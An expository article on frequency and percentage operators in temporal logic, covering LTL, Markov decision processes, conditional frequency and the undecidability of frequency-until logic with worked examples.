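# Frequency and percentage operators in temporal logic

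## Runs, temporal logic and systems with chance

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system should behave while it runs. An engineer writes a requirement, such as that no two threads of a program ever hold the same lock at the same time, and software checks it against a model of the system. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought to program verification in 1977, has an operator for "always". Frequency and percentage operators extend LTL by replacing "always" with a proportion.

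*Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic* (Bollig, Decker and Leucker, 2012) motivates extending LTL by citing a requirement from real-time computing that a system must meet its deadlines in at least 95% of all cases. The "always" operator of LTL cannot express this, because a single missed deadline makes "the system always meets its deadlines" false, just as missing every deadline would. LTL can also express the much weaker requirement that the system meets deadlines infinitely often, but a system that meets one deadline in a million satisfies it.

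Decker (2011), in *Temporal Logic for Properties with Relative Frequency*, describes "soft requirements", which a system may violate to some extent. One of his examples is a streaming protocol that tolerates a certain percentage of transmission errors. A plain LTL formula that lists every acceptable pattern of errors soon gets large, and some proportions cannot be expressed in LTL at any length, because LTL cannot count. Pierre Wolper showed in 1983 that it cannot even express that something holds at every other moment.

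### Linear temporal logic

A run is an infinite sequence of positions, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each position some atomic propositions hold and the others do not. An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no fact about the system at one moment, and the modeller chooses which ones to include. For example, if it only matters whether a program variable x is positive, and x is 5 at one position and 4 at the next, the single proposition "x is greater than zero" is true at both positions. Runs are infinite because the theory idealises systems such as web servers and operating systems, which have no planned end.

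Suppose a system faces one deadline at every position. In the run *met, met, missed, met, met, met, …*, it misses the deadline at position 2 and meets all the others. This run is enough to illustrate LTL's four temporal operators.

| Operator | Holds at position i when | On the example run, at position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at position i + 1 | X *met* is true |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at position i or at some later one | F *missed* is true, thanks to position 2 |
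| G φ ("always") | φ holds at position i and at all later ones | G *met* is false, because of position 2 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some position k ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i to k − 1 | *met* U *missed* is true, with k = 2 |

A run satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0. If w is a run and wᵏ is the same run with its first k positions removed, then w satisfies φ U ψ exactly when some k exists such that wᵏ satisfies ψ and wʲ satisfies φ for every j < k. LTL also has the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". X and U would be enough as temporal operators, since F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ is short for "not F not φ". G *met* therefore means that no miss ever happens, so a single miss makes it false.

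The operators also nest. G F *met* means that the system meets deadlines infinitely often, and F G *met* means that from some position on it meets them all, which is true of the example run. The formula G (*request* → F *answer*) requires that every request eventually gets an answer. Whether the part in brackets holds at position 5 can depend on what happens long after position 5. So a frequency operator may count positions where an observer could not yet confirm that the formula holds.

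### Chance and choice

LTL describes single runs. A system with random failures has many possible runs, some more likely than others. The usual model for such a system is a Markov chain, which has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. Each state is labelled with the atomic propositions that hold in it, so a path through the chain produces a run. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a controller also picks one of the available actions in each state, and that action determines the probabilities of the next state.

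*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, uses an MDP with four states, which we can call *start*, *choice*, *done* and *failed*. The system always moves from *start* to *choice*, where the controller picks one of two procedures for carrying out a task. The safe procedure finishes the task with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to *start*. The risky procedure finishes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to *failed*. Once the task is finished, the system stays in *done*. In *failed*, the controller can either leave the system there or reset it to *start*.

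A strategy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far, possibly at random. "Always use the safe procedure" is a memoryless strategy, since it looks only at the current state. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe a strategy that takes the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first visit to *choice* and the safe one on every later visit. This is a finite-memory strategy, since it needs only one bit of memory to record whether the first visit has happened. Fixing a strategy removes all choice and turns the MDP into a Markov chain. For a finite-memory strategy the chain is finite, and its states are essentially combinations of an MDP state and a memory value. With the one-bit strategy, the first attempt ends in *done* with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38, in *failed* with probability 0.2, and back at *start* with probability 0.42.

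The probability of a finite stretch of a run is the product of the probabilities along it, and these products determine the probability that a whole run satisfies an LTL formula. If the controller always plays safe, a run can alternate between *start* and *choice* forever, but the probability of n unsuccessful attempts in a row is 0.7ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. So F *done* holds with probability 1, even though it fails on that run.

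A Markov chain's long-run behavior depends on its bottom components, which are sets of states that can all reach one another and that the chain never leaves once it enters. With probability 1, a finite chain enters a bottom component and then visits every state in it infinitely often. If the controller always takes the risk and never resets, the chain has two bottom components, {*done*} and {*failed*}, and a run ends up in each with probability one half.

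End components play the corresponding role in an MDP. An end component is a set of states together with some of their actions, where these actions never lead out of the set and let the controller get from any state in it to any other. In the four-state example, the only end components are *done* and *failed*, each consisting of one state and the action of staying there. *Start* and *choice* do not form one, because both procedures may lead to *done*, which has no way back.

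If *done* has an extra action, "next task", which leads to *start*, all four states form a single end component. It contains a smaller one, which consists of *start*, *choice* and *done* without the risky action. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. The modified example also shows why a designer might care about proportions. If the controller always takes the risk, always resets and always goes on to the next task, the system is in *done* at one position in six over the long run, and in *failed* equally often. If the controller always uses the safe procedure, the system never fails, but it is in *done* at only 3 positions in 23.

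### Three problems, and what "decidable" means

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any run satisfies a given formula. No run satisfies "G *met* and F *missed*", for example. Checking satisfiability can show an engineer that two requirements contradict each other before anything is built. Model checking takes a system as well as a formula. For a system without chance, the problem is to decide whether all runs satisfy the formula, and for a Markov chain, it is to find the probability that a run does. Controller synthesis is the corresponding problem for an MDP. In *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU*, Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský (2015) define it as deciding, given an MDP, a formula and a number x between 0 and 1, whether some strategy makes the probability of the formula at least x, and constructing such a strategy if one exists.

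The number x applies to the share of runs on which the formula is true, whereas the 95% in the deadline requirement applies to the share of positions within one run.

A problem is decidable if there is an algorithm that halts on every input with the correct yes-or-no answer. An undecidable problem has no such algorithm, but some procedures may still work on many inputs, such as a search that finds a solution whenever one exists and otherwise runs forever. For LTL, all three problems are decidable on finite systems. The method for MDPs is worth following in some detail because most work on frequency operators starts from it.

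### The automata method for ordinary LTL

The method first translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the run one position at a time. The letter it reads at each position is the set of atomic propositions that hold there, and each letter allows exactly one move from the current state. The automaton has a list of pairs (L, K) of sets of its states. As *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) restates the condition, the automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in L only finitely often and those in K infinitely often.

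For the four-state system with the "next task" action, the requirement that tasks get done infinitely often and failures eventually stop is G F *done* and F G not *failed*. Three automaton states are enough, one for having just read *done*, one for *failed* and one for anything else. The single pair has the *failed* state in L and the *done* state in K.

The next step is to build the product of the MDP and the automaton, whose states are pairs of an MDP state and an automaton state. Whenever the MDP moves, the automaton reads the new letter and moves too. Since the automaton never has more than one possible move, the product gives the controller no new choices and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The automaton must be deterministic, or close to it, because a nondeterministic automaton may accept a run only by correctly guessing what comes later. In a system with chance, nobody can make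 that guess reliably before the random outcomes have happened.

What remains is a search for good end components:

1. For each pair (L, K), delete from the product all states in L, along with every action that might lead to one of them.
2. Compute the maximal end components of what is left, and mark those that contain a state in K as winning.
3. Compute the highest probability with which any strategy can reach a winning component.

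In the example, deleting *failed* also removes the risky procedure. The remaining states, *start*, *choice* and *done*, form one end component. The system starts in this component, which contains *done*, so the best possible probability is 1. The strategy that achieves it avoids the risky procedure and always goes on to the next task. If the first attempt had to be risky and there were no reset from *failed*, the best possible probability would be one half.

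The search can be limited to end components for two reasons. Under any strategy, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Inside an end component, a controller can visit every state infinitely often by picking among the component's actions at random. So the best probability within a component is either 0 or 1, and an overall probability between the two comes from the chance of reaching a component where it is 1. On a Markov chain the method is the same, with bottom components in place of end components.

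The automaton is what makes the procedure slow. For LTL the procedure takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, while the search through the product is polynomial in the product's size. The method is still used in practice. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) gives it as the standard algorithm. PRISM, a widely known model checker for probabilistic systems, bases its LTL checking on it and has used the Rabin condition by default from the beginning. Storm, another model checker, works with deterministic automata that have more general acceptance conditions.

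Rabin's condition cannot directly express a proportion, because it depends only on which automaton states recur forever. A run that misses one deadline in twenty and a run that misses one in ten both contain infinitely many hits and infinitely many misses. An automaton with enough states could tell these two runs apart, but no finite automaton with a Rabin condition can decide for every run whether it meets at least 95% of its deadlines.

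### Where the idea came from

The idea of specifying proportions grew out of work on availability, the ratio between the time a system functions correctly and its total uptime. In *Kleene, Rabin, and Scott are available*, Hoenicke, Meyer and Olderog (2010) had in mind sensor networks in which some sensors fail and recover. They extended regular expressions, which describe finite words, with checks that certain letters make up at least a given share of the word up to a marked point, so one can specify a network that is "up" more than 99% of the time. Decker's thesis, written in 2011, carried the idea over to LTL and infinite runs by attaching the proportion to "until". The 2012 paper made the logic known and included a proof that its satisfiability problem is undecidable. Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2020) repaired a flaw in that proof in *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"*,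 leaving the result unchanged. None of this early work involved chance, and Decker explicitly set Markov chains aside. Other researchers had already combined frequencies with chance before 2015. Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský cite an earlier logic that measures frequencies over a finite interval, with algorithms only for Markov chains and for a bounded fragment of the logic. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (2015) studied a proportional version of G on systems where random failures are acceptable if they are rare enough, and Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský took up the same operator for controller synthesis. The 2012 and 2015 papers all abbreviate their logic as fLTL, but the frequency-until logic of 2012 counts positions up to an event, while the frequency LTL of 2015 adds to ordinary LTL an operator that measures a share of the whole infinite run.

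## The "at least p of the time" operator

The frequency-globally operator adds a bound p, a fraction between 0 and 1, to the "always" of LTL. The deadline requirement becomes G≥0.95 *met*, which is true of a run when the system meets at least 95% of its deadlines in the long term. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* and Forejt et al. both allow any formula of their logic inside the operator.

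"Over the long run" needs a definition, because a run has infinitely many positions. Take a run w and a formula φ, and write a 1 at each position where φ holds and a 0 at each position where it does not. For every n, the average of the first n entries is the share of the first n positions at which φ holds. The run satisfies G≥p φ when

lim inf (n → ∞) of (1/n) · |{ i < n : wⁱ satisfies φ }| ≥ p

where wⁱ is again the run with its first i positions removed. The limit inferior is the lowest value to which these running shares keep returning. In other words, for any margin, however small, there is a point after which the running share never again falls below p by more than that margin. The margin matters. In the run *missed, missed, met, missed, met, missed, met, …* the share of met deadlines is below one half at every point, but it approaches one half, so the run satisfies G≥0.5 *met*.

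If the 1s and 0s are treated as rewards, the running share is their average. This is why *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) groups the operator with mean-payoff temporal logic, which puts bounds on long-run averages of rewards.

### When the share never settles

The definition uses a limit inferior because the plain limit may not exist, for example when a system meets one deadline, misses the next 2, meets the next 4, misses the next 8, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last.

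| Positions so far | Deadlines met | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | 21 | 1/3 |
| 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

Each bad block is twice as long as the good block before it, so the share is exactly 1/3 at the end of every bad block and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the good blocks. Its limit inferior is therefore 1/3 and its limit superior is 2/3. If the blocks grow faster, the share swings more widely. With lengths 1, 9, 81, 729 and so on, the two limits are 1/10 and 9/10.

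Forejt and colleagues therefore define two operators. The second, written Gsup≥p φ here, uses the limit superior instead of the limit inferior, so it is true when the share repeatedly reaches p or comes arbitrarily close to it. On the run with doubling blocks, G≥0.5 *met* is false and Gsup≥0.5 *met* is true. The limit inferior is the natural choice for a deadline requirement, because the limit superior would accept a system that fails for longer and longer stretches, as long as it recovers in between.

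On a finite Markov chain, the two versions agree with probability 1 because the share almost surely converges. In an MDP they can differ, because a controller with enough memory to count can produce the doubling blocks.

### Negation turns one version into the other

The two versions also need each other for negation. Let aₙ be the share of the first n positions at which φ holds. The share at which φ fails is then 1 − aₙ, and it is highest when aₙ is lowest, so the limit superior of 1 − aₙ equals 1 minus the limit inferior of aₙ. Now suppose G≥p φ is false. This means that the limit inferior of aₙ is below p, which is the same as saying that the limit superior of 1 − aₙ is above 1 − p. The same reasoning gives all four rules:

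| Formula | Equivalent to its negation |
|---|---|
| G≥p φ | Gsup>1−p (not φ) |
| G>p φ | Gsup≥1−p (not φ) |
| Gsup≥p φ | G>1−p (not φ) |
| Gsup>p φ | G≥1−p (not φ) |

Each negation swaps limit inferior with limit superior and "at least" with "more than". The second swap is easy to overlook. If a system meets every other deadline, G≥0.5 *met* is true, so its negation must be false. Gsup>0.5 *missed* is false on this run, but Gsup≥0.5 *missed* is true, so it can't be the negation.

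The same rules cover upper bounds. "The system misses at most 5% of its deadlines" means the same as G≥0.95 *met* when the limit superior measures the misses. The rules also let us push every "not" in a formula inward until it stands directly in front of an atomic proposition, a form that the algorithms for controllers rely on. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* has only the limit-inferior operator with "at least", but it allows "not" anywhere, so it can also express the limit-superior operator with "more than".

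### Finite prefixes and frequency 1

Changing the first m positions of a run can affect the truth of φ only at those positions, because the truth of φ at any later position depends only on the run from there on. The fraction of the first n positions where φ holds therefore changes by at most m/n, which goes to zero as n grows. So no finite prefix affects whether a run satisfies a frequency-globally formula. For example, a run that misses its first million deadlines and meets all the others satisfies G≥1 *met*, while a run that meets its first million deadlines may still fail G≥0.01 *met*.

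If the run has a fixed length, by contrast, an observer may know before it ends that the required percentage cannot be met. Antonelli and colleagues give the example of a generative AI system that produces six pictures of an engineer, of which three should show men and three women. If the first four all show men, the last two cannot restore the balance. An infinite run never reaches such a point, which bears on whether a percentage requirement of this kind can be a safety property.

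Since prefixes make no difference, G≥1 is weaker than G. It is also weaker than F G, which allows failures only up to some point. Suppose a system misses its deadlines at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It misses 10 of the first 1,000 deadlines and 20 of the first million. The misses never stop, but their share tends to zero, so the system meets deadlines with frequency 1. Four runs separate the formulas from one another:

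| Run | G *met* | F G *met* | G≥1 *met* | G≥0.95 *met* | G F *met* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed only at position 2 | false | true | true | true | true |
| Missed at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, … | false | false | true | true | true |
| Missed at every twentieth position | false | false | false | true | true |
| Met only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, … | false | false | false | false | true |

Each formula in the table implies the ones to its right. Requiring a frequency above 0 is stronger than requiring "infinitely often", because in the last run the system meets infinitely many deadlines but the frequency of met deadlines is 0.

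The weakness of G≥1 can be useful. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* gives the example of a network service that has to go down for maintenance infinitely often and cannot accept queries while it is down. It can still meet the requirement to handle queries with frequency 1 if maintenance becomes rarer and rarer. By contrast, in the frequency-until logic that Bollig and colleagues defined in 2012, an "until" with bound 1 is the same as the classical "until".

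### Formulas inside the operator

The formula under the operator may contain other temporal operators, and the exact percentage may then make no difference. If a run contains infinitely many answers, F *answer* holds at every position. If it contains finitely many, F *answer* fails at every position after the last one. Its frequency is therefore always 1 or 0, so G≥0.9 F *answer* means the same as G F *answer*, as it would with any other bound above 0. For the same reason, G≥0.9 G *met* means the same as F G *met*. A bound strictly between 0 and 1 makes a difference only for formulas that keep changing between true and false along the run.

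Frequency formulas can be nested. Since prefixes make no difference, G≥0.5 *up* has the same truth value at every position of a run, so G≥0.9 G≥0.5 *up* is equivalent to G≥0.5 *up*. It does not mean that, at 90% of moments, the system is up for about half of the time around that moment. Local limits like this need a device that counts within windows.

Because the inner frequency formula is either true throughout the run or false throughout it, a case distinction removes the nesting. Take G≥0.9 (*answer* or G≥0.5 *idle*):

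1. If G≥0.5 *idle* is true of the run, replace it with "true". The part in brackets then holds everywhere, and the whole formula is true.
2. If G≥0.5 *idle* is false of the run, replace it with "false". What remains is G≥0.9 *answer*.

The formula is therefore equivalent to "G≥0.5 *idle* or G≥0.9 *answer*", which has no nesting. Each such step writes the outer formula twice, once with "true" and once with "false", so the result can be exponentially longer than the original. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* briefly mentions this growth and says that nesting is not the main difficulty of the logic.

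### What "request implies answer" counts

Many requirements have the form "if this happens, that must follow". G≥p can be too weak for them, because an implication is true wherever its first part is false. For example, the LTL formula G (*request* → X *answer*) requires an answer at the position after every request. The relaxed version, G≥0.9 (*request* → X *answer*), counts every position without a request as a success. If requests arrive at 10% of positions and the system answers none of them, the implication still holds at the other 90%, and the system passes.

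The published examples have this form. Forejt and colleagues describe a cluster in which each server becomes either a load balancer or a worker. They require, with frequency at least 0.85, that a worker processes any request within two steps, and, with frequency at least 0.99, that a load balancer forwards any request at the next step and eventually gets a confirmation. A worker that receives requests at one position in ten and processes none of them has a score of 0.9, above its bound of 0.85. A load balancer could ignore all its requests and still meet its bound if they filled no more than 1% of positions.

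In general, suppose requests fill a share r of the positions and the system answers a share s of them. The implication fails only at unanswered requests, so its frequency is 1 − r(1 − s). For a bound of 95%, this gives:

| Share of positions with a request | Smallest share of requests the system must answer to reach 95% | Bound that would force it to answer 95% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 97.5% |
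| 10% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 5% | none | 99.75% |
| 1% | none | 99.95% |

The last column could solve the problem if r were known and constant, but usually it is neither, and the system may be able to influence it. For example, a server that turns new clients away receives fewer requests and so improves its score. Replacing the implication with "and" does not help either, because G≥0.9 (*request* and X *answer*) counts only answered requests but still divides by all positions. A system that answers every request would score 10% in the example.

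People who check recorded business processes against rules call a rule "vacuously satisfied" when it holds only because its trigger never occurs. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) gives the example of the rule that whenever activity a occurs, activity b must eventually follow. The sequence b, b, c, d satisfies this rule only because it contains no a. In ordinary LTL, vacuous satisfaction is mostly a nuisance, since a single unanswered request still makes G (*request* → X *answer*) false. Under a percentage operator, positions without a request count as successes and offset the unanswered requests.

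### Counting only the requests

The repair is to divide by the number of requests. Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki (2011), in *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking*, introduced an operator that does this, four years before the 2015 papers on controllers. Their conditional frequency formula Q≥q ⟨ψ | χ⟩ is true of a run w when

lim inf (n → ∞) of |{ i < n : wⁱ satisfies ψ and χ }| / |{ i < n : wⁱ satisfies χ }| ≥ q

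Upper bounds use the limit superior. Q≥0.9 ⟨X *answer* | *request*⟩ means the system answers at least 90% of its requests at the next position. A system that answers none of them has a score of 0, however rare requests are.

The two measures can differ widely, as they do in the four-state system with the states *done* and *failed*. If the controller always takes the risky procedure and always resets, each of these two states occurs at one position in six. The rule "if an attempt has just ended, it ended in *done*" holds everywhere except in *failed*, so its frequency is 5/6, or about 83%. The conditional frequency of *done*, given *done* or *failed*, is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/6) = 1/2, which is the procedure's actual success rate.

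The gap is larger still when requests become increasingly rare. If requests arrive only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the system ignores them all, the implication has frequency 1 and the conditional frequency is 0. If only finitely many requests arrive, the conditional frequency stops changing after the last one. A run with ten requests, nine of them answered, has a conditional frequency of exactly 0.9. The finite prefix ending at the last request determines this value, whereas no finite prefix determines whether G≥p holds.

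The ratio does not exist if no request ever arrives. Tomita and colleagues make the formula true by definition in that case. Process analysts, who compute the same ratio on finite records, have chosen differently. Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications*, call the ratio "confidence" and leave it undefined when the condition never occurs. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes a "fulfillment ratio" that is 0 in that case. "True" seems right if requests come from outside and the system cannot affect them, because the system has done nothing wrong. If the system can discourage requests, it could satisfy the formula by preventing them all, and a designer could add G F *request* to the requirement to rule that out.

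Combining several rules brings back a version of the original problem. Cecconi and colleagues give an example with two rules for treating unstable angina. One rule, about tests before certain prescriptions, applies 100 times, and the staff follow it every time. The other, that a patient with severe chest pain must get nitroglycerin immediately, applies twice, and they follow it once. The average of the two ratios is 75%, which Cecconi and colleagues consider misleading because there is only one violation in 102 cases. But the pooled figure of about 99% does not show that the staff broke the nitroglycerin rule half the time. A separate bound for each rule avoids both problems.

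### What the 2011 logic can check

The logic of Tomita and colleagues, called probabilistic frequency temporal logic, also has an operator P for the probability that a run satisfies a formula. P≥0.95 applied to Q≥0.9 ⟨X *answer* | *request*⟩ means that, with probability at least 0.95, a run answers at least 90% of its requests. The Q operator can also carry a time interval. In one of their examples, a quantity x must equal 10 at more than 80% of the time points from 0 to 20. This allows x to deviate by any amount at a few time points, whereas "x is always between 8 and 12" allows a small deviation at every time point.

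Tomita and colleagues had no algorithm for the full logic, because the standard automata cannot evaluate a limit. They also consider a "stable" reading without limits, under which the share itself has to satisfy the bound at every point from some position on. The run *missed, missed, met, missed, met, …* from above satisfies "at least one half" with limits but violates it under the stable reading. The stable reading suits automata better, but it still requires unbounded counting. For "more than 9/10 of requests", a machine could add 1 for each answered request, subtract 9 for each failed one, and accept if the total is positive from some point on, but no finite automaton can store this total because it may grow arbitrarily large.

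The paper gives algorithms for two parts of the logic instead. One part allows a P around a single temporal operator, such as Q, whose arguments depend only on the current state, and the algorithm works on finite Markov chains. For the unbounded Q operator it takes these steps:

1. Find the bottom components of the chain and compute the long-run share of time that a run spends in each of their states.
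2. For every component that contains a *request* state, divide the share of states that satisfy both formulas by the share of *request* states, and compare the result with the bound.
3. Compute the probability of reaching a component that passes.
4. For components without *request* states, work out the probability that the requests before arrival there already satisfied the bound. This involves an infinite sum, which the algorithm cuts off once the rest is negligible.

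For a bounded interval, the algorithm counts the requests and answered requests in a run so far. Its running time grows with the square of the number of states and the cube of the interval's upper end. Because of the restriction on the arguments, X *answer* cannot appear inside Q. To check the request example, a modeller would have to build the outcome into the states, for instance with a proposition that holds when a request has just received its answer.

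The other part allows nested formulas, provided that every time interval is finite. An exact method for discrete time rewrites a bounded percentage as an ordinary formula with many X operators, but that formula grows exponentially with the length of the interval. Tomita and colleagues use simulation instead, which also works for Markov chains with infinitely many states. Their program generates and checks random runs one at a time until it can decide, at error rates the user chose in advance, whether the formula's probability is above or below the required threshold. If the true probability is within a user-set margin of the threshold, the error rates no longer apply and the program may return either verdict.

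## Counting up to an event, and why it becomes undecidable

Since finite prefixes do not affect the frequency-globally operator, it cannot express that a machine works normally for 99% of the time before it shuts down. In 2012, Bollig and colleagues expressed such requirements by relaxing "until" instead of "always".

The frequency-until operator, written U≥r, requires φ only at a share r of the positions before ψ, instead of at all of them. A run w satisfies φ U≥r ψ when there is a position j such that

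wʲ satisfies ψ, and |{ i < j : wⁱ satisfies φ }| ≥ r · j

If r is 0, φ no longer matters and the formula means F ψ. The formula "true U≥r ψ" also means F ψ, whatever r is, because "true" holds everywhere.

In their 2020 erratum, Bollig and colleagues illustrate the definition with the formula a U≥1/2 b and a run that begins with *c b a a b b* and then repeats *c* forever.

| Position | Letter | Number of a's before it | Share of a's before it | Balance |
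|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | b | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | a | 1 | 1/3 | −1/2 |
| 4 | b | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | b | 2 | 2/5 | −1/2 |

The letter b occurs at positions 1, 4 and 5. The share of a's is too low at positions 1 and 5, but it is exactly one half at position 4. One such position is enough, so the run satisfies the formula. The balance in the last column is the number of a's minus half the number of positions so far. An algorithm can update it by adding 1 − r after each position where φ holds and subtracting r after any other position. The formula is true if ψ holds at some position where the balance is not negative.

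The operator can be weaker than it looks because one position is enough to satisfy it. If *up* means that the machine is working, *up* U≥0.95 *inspection* is true if the machine has been up at least 95% of the time before just one inspection, even if it is broken at every other inspection. To cover every inspection, a designer can negate a formula about failures. "Not (*down* U≥0.05 *inspection*)" is true when, at every inspection, the machine has been down for less than 5% of the time before it, provided that no inspection happens at position 0.

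### What the operator adds to LTL

A language is regular if a finite automaton can recognise it, and every LTL formula describes a regular language of runs. The frequency-until operator goes further. For example, take all runs that consist of k a's, then k b's, and then c forever, where k can be any number. A simple case of a construction from the 2012 paper describes them:

(a U≥1/2 G c) and (b U≥1/2 G c) and G (b → G not a)

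Suppose the endless stretch of c's begins at position n, so G c holds from n onward. Picking a later position only adds c's to the count, so the part about a's is true only if a's fill at least half of the first n positions. The same goes for b's, so there must be exactly n/2 of each. The last part puts the a's before the b's.

No finite automaton can recognise this language. An automaton with 100 states that reads 101 a's must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's, and it then processes the rest of the input identically in both cases. With three letters and a bound of 1/3, the same construction describes k a's, then k b's, then k d's, then c forever. This language is not even context-free, so an automaton with a single stack can't recognise it either.

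### How two inequalities make an equality

The two lower bounds in the formula above together force an equality. If at least half of the letters in a stretch belong to some group and at least half do not, then exactly half belong to it. The undecidability proof depends on this.

The proof starts from the two-counter Minsky machine, which Marvin Minsky described in a 1967 book. This machine is a finite program with two counters that each hold a whole number from 0 upwards. At each step, it adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter that is not zero, or tests that a counter is zero. These operations are enough to simulate any computer program, because a single number can encode the contents of a whole memory. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever reaches its final step.

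Bollig and colleagues turn each machine into a formula that some run satisfies exactly when the machine reaches its final step. An algorithm that decided satisfiability for the frequency-until logic could therefore also decide whether a machine reaches its final step. That problem is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

### Writing a computation as a run

The example computation in the erratum has six steps. The counters start at (0, 0) and go through (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 2). The third step changes nothing because it only tests that counter 2 is zero.

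A run can record such a computation by writing the counters as rows of letters, with a's for counter 1 and b's for counter 2. Let small letters give the values before a step and capital letters the values after it. The last two steps then look like this, with a bar as separator and # as padding that continues forever:

a a b *dec1* A B | a b *inc2* A B B | # # # …

The single letter *dec1* stands for subtracting 1 from counter 1, and the single letter *inc2* stands for adding 1 to counter 2.

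Ordinary LTL can enforce much of this format. It can require that the letters come in the right order, that the steps follow the program, that the computation begins and ends with the right steps, and that no B appears right after a step that tests whether counter 2 is zero. It cannot check the arithmetic, which requires that the capital letters in each step show the correct new values and that the next row of small letters copy the last row of capital letters.

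Take the copying between the two steps above, which covers the stretch "*dec1* A B | a b". Bollig and colleagues arrange the letters in three pairs: a with A, b with B, and step letters with separators. There are eight ways to pick one member from each pair, and the formula requires each of the eight selections to fill at least half of the stretch. This makes the numbers match:

1. The selections {a, b, step} and {A, B, separator} have no letter in common and together cover the stretch, so each of them fills exactly half.
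2. The selections {A, b, step} and {a, B, separator} also fill exactly half each, for the same reason.
3. {a, b, step} and {A, b, step} therefore have the same size, and they differ only in a and A. So there are as many a's as A's.
4. The same comparison with b and B shows that there are as many b's as B's.

The formula checks the arithmetic inside a step by counting the step letter as one of the counter letters. An *inc2* counts as an extra b, and a *dec1* as an extra A. In "a b *inc2* A B B", the b and the *inc2* together match the two B's, so counter 2 has gone up by 1.

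### The flaw in the 2012 proof and its repair

The 2012 proof used the same idea, but its equalities could fail. A typical condition was "b U≥1/2 ℓ and B U≥1/2 ℓ", where ℓ is a letter that marks the start of the next step. It was supposed to force equal numbers of b's and B's before the next ℓ. But the operator accepts any later ℓ, and the two halves of the condition may use different ones. Consider a run that begins

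b b B ℓ B B ℓ

Before the first ℓ, two of the three letters are b's, so the half about b's is true. Before the second ℓ, three of the six letters are B's, so the half about B's is also true. The first block nevertheless has two b's and only one B. The other parts of the 2012 formula restrict runs further, but a run with wrong counter values could still satisfy the whole formula.

Bollig and colleagues credit Paul Gastin with pointing out the problem. Patricia Bouyer, Nicolas Markey and Raj Mohan Matteplackel discussed it in a 2014 paper on averages in LTL and mentioned that the proof could be patched, but the corrected proof appeared only with the erratum.

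The erratum ties every condition to a position that occurs only once in the run. For copying, this is the position of the final step. All eight conditions now have to use the same position, so the equalities are exact. The price is that each equality now covers the whole stretch from the current step to the final one, which may include many blocks. The proof separates the blocks by working backwards:

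- From the last step before the final one, the stretch contains only one copied row, so that row is correct.
- From the step before that, the stretch contains two copied rows. The numbers match in total and they match in the later row, so they also match in the earlier row.
- The argument continues in this way back to the start of the computation.

Checking the arithmetic inside steps works similarly but runs up to a separator, so the separators along the way have to cancel out. The erratum therefore alternates two kinds of separator, and each condition runs up to the last separator of the same kind as the next one, which leaves equal numbers of both kinds in between. Steps that test for zero have a third kind of separator, which cancels the step letter.

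Every frequency bound in the proof is one half, so restricting the logic to simple percentages would not make it decidable. Model checking is also undecidable. A system with one state for each letter, in which any state can follow any state, including itself, produces every possible run. All its runs satisfy "not φ" exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.

In a closely related case, Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel gave formulas numerical values based on averages instead of making them true or false. Antonelli and colleagues note that even approximating these values is undecidable.

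### "Eventually" and "most of the past" are enough

The proof in the erratum uses "next", "until" and frequency-until, but a logic without these operators can also be undecidable. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, 2020) shows this for a very small logic over finite words. Its only temporal operators are F, G and past majority, written PM. The formula PM φ is true at position i when at least half of the positions before i satisfy φ.

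One of their examples concerns requests (r) and grants (g):

G (r ↔ not g) and G PM r and G F (g and PM g)

Every position has either a request or a grant. At every position, requests make up at least half of the past, so grants never outnumber requests. Because the word is finite, the last part of the formula must also hold at the last position. That position must therefore be a grant, and grants must make up at least half of the past there. The word r r g g g illustrates how this works.

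| Position | Letter | Requests before it | Grants before it | PM r | PM g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r | 0 | 0 | true | true |
| 1 | r | 1 | 0 | true | false |
| 2 | g | 2 | 0 | true | false |
| 3 | g | 2 | 1 | true | false |
| 4 | g | 2 | 2 | true | true |

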